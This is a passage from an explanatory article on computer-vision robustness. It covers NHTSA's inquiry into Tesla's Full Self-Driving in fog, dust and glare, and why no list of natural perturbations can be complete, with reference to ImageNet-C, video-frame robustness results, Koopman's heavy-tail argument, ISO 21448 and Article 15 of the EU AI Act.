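The warning also has to come early. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to detect fog or dust after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. Suppose a car enters fog at 100 km/h and its cameras can make out a stopped vehicle at 80 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 42 metres before it starts to slow down, and hard braking takes about 55 metres more. The car hits the stopped vehicle even if the system warns the driver as soon as that vehicle is visible, so the system has to warn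 about the fog before any obstacle appears.

### Late warnings and uncounted crashes

NHTSA is concerned that FSD fails to detect poor visibility, fails to warn the driver appropriately, or both. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA has not published how many crashes involved each failure. It also learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

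These crashes may involve two separate failures, one in detecting the vehicle and one in detecting that the view was poor. A better warning would help with the second but would not make the software better at finding vehicles in fog.

Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Even then, it might not have prevented them, because an earlier warning could still come too late. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency says it is concerned about both the original detection system and the updated version.

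The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate for fog, dust or glare from these figures, because NHTSA has asked for the miles driven each month with and without FSD, but not for the miles driven in those conditions. Nine crashes could be many or few, depending on how much FSD is used in them, and human drivers crash in these conditions too. The investigation can find a fault in the warning system without settling whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than an unassisted driver.

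It is also unclear whether all nine cases involve natural perturbations in the strict sense, because NHTSA has not said publicly whether an attentive driver could have seen the obstacles in time. If such a driver could not have, better recognition would not have been enough, and the car should have slowed down.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Much of Tesla's defence is secret. Nearly all of the 55 documents that Land Line found on NHTSA's page for the first inquiry were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. One of them, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold information about eight crashes. The company did not respond to a request for comment from Axios (2024) when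 the inquiry opened. Companies may ask for confidentiality, and doing so isn't evidence of a defect, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking Tesla's analysis of the crashes.

Musk has said publicly that he dropped radar because it added noise and because people drive with their eyes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The noise argument is a serious engineering one, because a car with two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the car must either brake, perhaps for nothing, or ignore a warning that may be right.

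The second reason is weaker in fog, because people can't see far in dense fog either, and they also crash. Drivers can squint, lower the sun visor or slow down when they can't see well. Even if cameras matched human eyes in every respect, the car would still need software that slows it down when visibility is poor.

Tesla also claimed during an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture. That could preserve detail that processing removes, but not detail lost in overexposed pixels. It would help less in fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

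Tesla also cites the size of its fleet. In a post that NHTSA quotes, the company wrote that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so FSD can react safely to any strange situation, however rare. A large fleet collects more pictures of rare conditions, but they only help if Tesla finds, labels and trains on them. NHTSA has therefore asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contain.

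Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla wrote that it can drive in a whiteout. NHTSA quotes 15 such public statements and posts, and asks whether they are accurate and whether they imply more automation than the system has. Tesla also states, in small print on its website, that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous.

NHTSA's request covers a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and all related messages, tests and data. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. Its contents are not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so it doesn't prove that Tesla regretted removing the radar.

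According to 快科技, earlier reports described Tesla engineers warning that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. They also quoted a private message in which Musk reportedly accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no radar was good enough at the time.

### Withstanding, handing over or adding a sensor

A carmaker can try to make its software work in fog and glare, have the car detect these conditions and hand control to the driver, or add a sensor that fog and glare don't affect.

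Training on similarly degraded pictures can make the software more robust, but it can't restore information that never reached the sensor. The car can compensate by slowing down, provided it can measure how far ahead its cameras can detect objects. In the fog example above, the driver could stop within 80 metres from about 88 km/h at most, so 100 km/h was too fast. Braking also carries a risk, since a car that brakes sharply for a thin patch of mist may be hit from behind.

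Handing over depends on a detector that rarely gives false alarms. If $p$ is the share of driving time with a badly degraded view, $d$ the share of those cases that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of clear driving in which it warns by mistake, the share of warnings that are genuine is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose the view is badly degraded in one minute out of 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of these minutes but also warns in 1% of the clear ones. Only about 9% of its warnings would be correct, and drivers would probably learn to ignore them. With a stricter threshold, the detector would give fewer false alarms but miss more real fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla about this trade-off, including any changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce mistaken braking in poor visibility.

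In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This makes false alerts less annoying, but a driver who is looking away may miss a real one. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affects drivers. It also notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

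Even a timely alert helps only if the driver is paying attention, and people tend to pay less attention when a system usually works. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check the driver's face and eyes. But according to the owner's manual, as reported in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), this monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Low sun could therefore weaken both safeguards at once, by dazzling the road-facing cameras and giving the driver a reason to put on sunglasses.

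Radar is much less affected by fog and dust than cameras are, because its radio waves pass through both far better than light does. It uses the echoes to measure an object's distance and relative speed. But it can't read a sign or the colour of a traffic light, and Playtech notes that it can pick up stray reflections and misinterpret objects. A person also returns a much weaker echo than a car, so it is uncertain whether Tesla's old radar would have prevented the death in Arizona.

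A car with radar still has to detect when its cameras have a poor view. When the radar picks up an obstacle that the cameras don't show, the software has to decide whether the cameras are missing something. In clear air the echo may well be a false alarm from a bridge or a metal plate, but in fog the software should give it more weight. Radar does give the car some information to act on when the cameras fail, even if the driver doesn't respond.

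That advantage matters more when a car has no driver. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial use in Austin, Texas, of a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). When the view is too poor, a passenger can't take over in the usual way, so the car has to slow down or stop safely by itself. NHTSA had earlier asked Tesla how its robotaxis cope with bad weather, but the company declared all its answers confidential, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

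## Why no list of natural perturbations is complete

A self-driving car has to cope with whatever appears in front of its cameras, including things no engineer thought to test. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). Engineers can add disco balls to their tests, but the car will still encounter other things they didn't anticipate.

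The argument that no list of natural perturbations can be complete has five premises, some much stronger than others: perturbations can combine, many vary continuously, new kinds keep appearing, a classifier that passes the tested cases can still fail untested ones, and nobody knows how often the untested cases occur.

### Changes combine

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities, one at a time, which makes 75 cases. On a real road, several conditions can occur together, such as snow, darkness and a dirty lens. Combining two different corruptions in the same picture gives 105 pairs, each with 25 combinations of severity, for a total of 2,625 cases. Combining three gives 455 sets, each with 125 combinations of severity, for a total of 56,875.

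To count every combination, treat each corruption as having six states: absent, or present at one of the five severities. The total is

$$6^{15}=470{,}184{,}984{,}576$$

This count includes the unaltered picture and ignores the order in which a program applies the corruptions. A computer that classifies 1,000 pictures a second would need about 15 years to classify every version of a single photograph.

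The figure of 470 billion overstates the problem, because most of these pictures would be unrecognisable and so fall outside the definition of a natural perturbation. Altındiş and colleagues found that combining just four corruptions at severity 3 made pictures unrecognisable. Testing all corruptions singly and in pairs is feasible. It would involve 2,700 cases, or 135 million pictures for the whole ImageNet validation set, 36 times as many as in ImageNet-C.

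Fifteen corruptions is a short list compared with the hazard analysis by Zendel and colleagues, which has 947 entries. Those entries form almost 448,000 pairs, even without counting different severities.

### Many changes have no natural steps

The five severities are a convention. The strength of low sun varies continuously, and a sticker can be anywhere on a sign, at any angle. Digital images limit the number of distinct variations, so Pei and colleagues could check every level of brightness for a photograph.

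Listing every case soon becomes impractical for stickers. A sticker 20 pixels wide fits into a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in 42,025 positions. If it can also have 36 different angles, there are about 1.5 million placements, and two such stickers can be placed in more than a trillion ways. A complete list does exist in a trivial sense, because the number of possible digital pictures of this size is finite, but that number has more than 360,000 digits.

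Testing a coarse grid of positions can miss failures, because a classifier that passes at two neighbouring points may still fail somewhere between them. Pei and colleagues found this with brightness.

### New kinds keep appearing

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes a fault his team found in an early recognition system. The system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training pictures apparently included no rain or construction sites, where people wear such clothing. Koopman also asks how a self-driving car would interpret a pedestrian with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Anyone could have listed yellow raincoats or printed T-shirts beforehand, but it seems nobody thought of them.

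Other surprises involve only familiar things. A person resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A self-driving car should stop at the fixed sign and then drive on, but at the worker's sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

Whether a perturbation counts as a new kind depends partly on how broadly the list's entries are worded. "Anything that throws moving spots of light" covers both a disco ball and sunlight through leaves. A last entry reading "anything else" would make the list complete, but a tester couldn't make a picture from it. The claim that no list is complete therefore applies to lists specific enough to test from, and for those it is hard to dispute.

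### Neighbouring video frames

Engineers have no law for predicting how a classifier will label images that fall between two it has labelled correctly. They don't test every case of a bridge either, but they can infer how it will carry untested loads because they understand how loads act on steel. A bridge that has carried 40 tonnes, for example, will carry 30 in the same place.

The best evidence comes from changes that nobody had named in advance. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2021) introduces ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a collection of frames from ordinary videos. For each video, it includes one frame chosen at random and up to ten frames on either side, which covers about 0.3 seconds in each direction.

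Frames so close together can still differ a lot if the camera or the object moves quickly, so four trained annotators compared each neighbouring frame with the chosen one. They rejected the neighbour if the movement, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one of the two. They saw one pair at a time, because people easily overlook large changes in a longer sequence. The annotators then reviewed all rejected and doubtful pairs together, and a pair counted as similar only if a strict majority agreed. They accepted 1,109 of 1,314 chosen frames and 21,070 of 26,029 pairs.

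The score counts a classifier as correct only if it labels every similar frame correctly:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{pm-}k}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b\in\mathcal N_k(a_i)}\mathcal L\big(f(b),y_i\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is one of $N$ chosen frames, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal N_k(a_i)$ is the set of similar frames up to $k = 10$ places away. The loss $\mathcal L$ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a single error among about 20 frames makes the whole set count as wrong.

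Across 47 classifiers, the median accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on the worst similar frame than on the chosen one. In a second collection, made from YouTube videos, the median drop was 10 points. The table gives some ImageNet-Vid-Robust results in per cent.

| Model and training | Chosen frame | Worst similar frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50, with JPEG compression added | 68.8 | 53.2 | 15.6 |
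| ResNeXt-101, with adversarial perturbations | 54.3 | 40.8 | 13.5 |
| ResNet-50, retrained on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50, retrained on the worst frames | 36.2 | 29.8 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-152, retrained on video frames | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| CLIP | 95.3 | 89.2 | 6.1 |

(For the ResNeXt-101, the 2021 paper prints a drop of 12.4, but its own accuracies give 13.5, as does the appendix of the preprint by Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019).)

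Researchers suspected that video compression was damaging some frames, but training on any one of several corruptions, including JPEG compression, noise and blur, hardly changed the drop in accuracy between frames. Retraining on the worst frames reduced the drop but greatly lowered accuracy. Training a network on a list of known changes did little to prepare it for differences between frames that weren't on the list.

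The drop of 16 points looks worse than it is, because the score is based on the worst of about 20 frames. A classifier that made errors at random in only 1% of frames would make at least one error in 18% of sets of 20. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues used a less strict measure, and its best classifiers lost only about 3%. The chosen frames were also hard for many of the classifiers to begin with, so a tiny difference between frames could probably often change the answer.

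A car can average its classifier's predictions over several frames, which removes many isolated errors. But averaging takes time, and Shankar and colleagues say it works less well when the system must respond immediately than when it can process a finished video.

A classifier that passes a test is still more likely to succeed on similar cases, though not certain to. Classifiers that did better on the chosen frames also did better on the worst ones. Mintun and colleagues found much the same with unfamiliar corruptions, on which training methods lost part of their advantage but rarely all of it.

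### Rare conditions may be common together

Gaps in the list may matter even if each missing condition is very rare, because there may be many of them. Koopman (2018) gives an example in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Suppose a self-driving system meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles. They will see about 1,000 surprises. These could come from 100 kinds of surprise that each occur once in 100 million miles, or from 100,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 billion miles.

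If the engineers repair every kind they have seen, the expected rate of the remaining surprises is

$$R(n)=\sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_i n}$$

where $r_i$ is how often kind $i$ occurs per mile and $n$ is the number of test miles. The factor $e^{-r_i n}$ is the chance that kind $i$ didn't occur during the test, assuming that surprises occur independently.

With 100 kinds, $r_i n$ is 10, so the testers see each kind about ten times and will probably miss none. Surprises then occur about once every 22 billion miles. With 100,000 kinds, $r_i n$ is 0.01, and the testers see only about 1% of the kinds. After a billion miles and roughly 1,000 repairs, surprises still occur once every 1.01 million miles, instead of once every million.

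A distribution has a heavy tail if its many rare cases together make up a large share of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that test-driving a car and fixing each failure might never make it safe enough if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution.

The calculation assumes that each repair fixes exactly one kind. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because training on one alteration often helps with similar ones. If the 100,000 kinds formed 1,000 groups, and repairing one kind fixed its whole group, the remaining rate would be one surprise in 2.7 million miles. But some repairs fail. Koopman cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo, a robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses.

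It is also uncertain how heavy the tail is. On his 2018 slide, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and in the later essay he still says only that experts expect it. A company with a large fleet could check whether its surprises repeat. With 100 kinds, about 900 of the 1,000 surprises in the example would be repeats, but with 100,000 kinds only about five would be. The result would depend on how finely the company sorts them, since a yellow raincoat and a yellow safety vest could count as one kind or two.

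### Sampling real conditions instead of listing them

A tester doesn't need a list if she can draw pictures at random from real use. The earlier calculation, that 3,000 passes in a row support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, holds whether the failures come from snow, disco balls or a cause nobody has identified.

Sampling can estimate the overall rate of surprises even when their distribution has a heavy tail. In Koopman's example, the testers see about 1,000 surprises however many kinds there are, which is enough to estimate the rate to within a few per cent. A regulator could therefore use sampling to find that a car is too dangerous to approve, even if the heavy tail left the engineers unable to say what to fix.

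The main obstacle is the amount of driving required. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in avoiding deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. At the rate Tesla claims for all its cars, they cover a billion miles in about five days. But those miles are driven in customers' cars after they go on sale, and they test only the software that was driving. They also help only if the company records failures reliably, which Tesla told NHTSA it had not always been able to do.

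DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that random testing may also waste almost the whole test budget on safe cases. A tester can instead show the classifier snow 100 times as often as it occurs and give each failure in snow a weight of 1/100. But she has to know how often it snows to calculate that weight, and nobody has such figures for most conditions.

All sampling assumes that future use will resemble the sample. Testing a car in Texas in summer provides little evidence about how it will perform in Norway in January. Strictly speaking, testing also has to start again whenever the maker changes the software.

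### Restricting the operating conditions

A maker can also declare a system fit only for certain roads, weather, light and speeds. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes a definition that includes road type, weather and traffic events.

Restricting the conditions in which a classifier is used works well if the maker controls the surroundings. A camera that inspects bottles on a conveyor belt can sit under a hood with its own lamps, away from fog and low sun. Restrictions help less on public roads. Excluding snow, frost and fog would leave 12 of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, which can still be combined in about 2.2 billion ways. Stickers, reflections and disco balls also occur on clear, dry days, so limits on weather don't exclude them.

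An autonomous car also has to stay within the conditions it can handle. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that existing safety concepts rely too much on human supervision and on already identified hazards. A driver can see fog ahead and take over, but a car without a driver has to detect by itself that it is about to leave its operating conditions. Fog can also form during a journey, when it is too late for the car to refuse to set off.

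Restricting the conditions in which a car may drive itself works only if the maker can describe the limits precisely, the car can recognise them in time, and nothing dangerous and unlisted happens within them. To meet the last requirement, the maker still needs a complete list of dangers, though a shorter one.

### Training for general robustness

People can recognise objects without a list of possible perturbations. A driver who has never seen a disco ball in the street still recognises a person carrying one. If a classifier could learn whatever people rely on, nobody would need to list the perturbations in advance.

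Training on very large datasets has made classifiers somewhat more robust. CLIP's drop of 6.1 points between video frames was less than half the median drop. The results on LAION-C also suggest that some robustness carries over to unfamiliar changes.

But the CLIP model that did best on the video frames was misled by handwritten notes about two-thirds of the time. Testing it only on video would not have revealed this weakness.

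People's robustness is also limited, both on LAION-C and in fog. Koopman says that drivers get through unfamiliar situations partly by noticing that something is odd and slowing down. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of the road. He slowed down before he realised that the dog was straining against a leash too thin for him to see.

A developer who relies on a classifier's general robustness has to assume that good results on the changes they tested extend to changes they didn't test. The evidence so far only partly supports this assumption.

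### Detecting trouble and stopping

A car that detects an unfamiliar situation doesn't have to interpret it correctly, as long as it can slow down, stop or request help. Robotaxi companies already have staff who advise their cars remotely in such situations.

Koopman considers these remote assistants essential and says four things have to go right. The car has to know when to ask for help. The assistant has to understand the situation, which can take tens of seconds. The assistant then needs enough time and control to resolve it. Finally, the assistant must rarely make mistakes, because the car usually can't detect them. A power cut in a city could make many cars ask for help at once.

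The hardest part is detecting when a system should ask for help, because machine-learning systems tend to be too confident in unfamiliar situations. Even a separate detector can fail, as ViM did on badly exposed photographs. Testing a detector also requires pictures of conditions engineers haven't thought of, so the list of test conditions can't be complete either. Detection is easier than recognition in one respect, because a detector can flag doubtful images as long as false alarms stay rare.

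In his 2018 slides, Koopman recommended pairing the complex software that plans and controls a car's movements with a simple, conventionally programmed system that blocks unsafe actions. For perception based on machine learning, he wrote only three question marks. A simple program can check whether a planned path runs into a known obstacle, but it can't check whether the cameras have missed an obstacle.

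Detecting trouble and stopping works only if the detector recognises unlisted conditions early enough and the car can stop safely where it is. The late warnings in the Tesla crashes show that detection can come too late even in common conditions.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

A voluntary standard for the car industry is based on the premise that engineers won't know every dangerous scenario. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. An older series, ISO 26262, covers broken sensors and other electronic faults, and a third standard covers attacks on a car's security. ISO 21448 explicitly includes a system's lack of robustness in varying environmental conditions, which it describes as relevant to machine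 learning.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For a car that reads signs, the four areas might include these examples:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | low sun in which the car has misread signs during tests | light rain in which it has passed its tests |
| Unknown | a sticker in a harmful place that nobody has tried | a harmless pattern of shadows that nobody has tried |

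*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the aim is to reduce both known and unknown hazards. Engineers search and test to find unknown hazards, then make the known ones safe. The possible measures ISO lists include changing the system, restricting its functions and handing control to the driver. The maker also has to watch for new problems after the car goes on sale.

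In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A single known hazard such as low sun may cause more crashes than thousands of unknown ones. Engineers also have to consider that dangerous conditions can coincide. If commuters drive east in heavy morning traffic, low sun and dense traffic occur together far more often than their separate frequencies suggest.

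Makers have to assess the known hazardous scenarios one by one. For the unknown ones, they have to show by statistical testing that the "likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario leading to hazardous behaviour" is small enough. The standard therefore doesn't require a complete list, which would be impossible, but the testing relies on sampling, so it still needs many miles and a representative sample.

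### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also requires robustness without listing the conditions a system must withstand. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle, but it specifies no weather conditions, severity levels or minimum score. Its second paragraph treats how to measure appropriate levels as a technical question that still needs work, and gives the European Commission a role in that work.

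After a delay agreed in 2026, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include some kinds of biometric identification. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws in Annex I. Cars have their own EU approval rules, so Article 15 probably won't apply to them directly.

According to a non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. It mentions adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The same sticker would therefore be a security issue if somebody designed it to mislead a classifier, but a robustness issue if it was placed by chance.

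If the law named ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions instead of using open wording, makers could train on exactly those and pass without being prepared for anything else. But the open wording leaves makers uncertain about what is required. For example, the maker of a scanner that reads skin photographs can't tell from the article how many kinds of lighting, skin and camera it has to test, or what loss of accuracy would still be appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.
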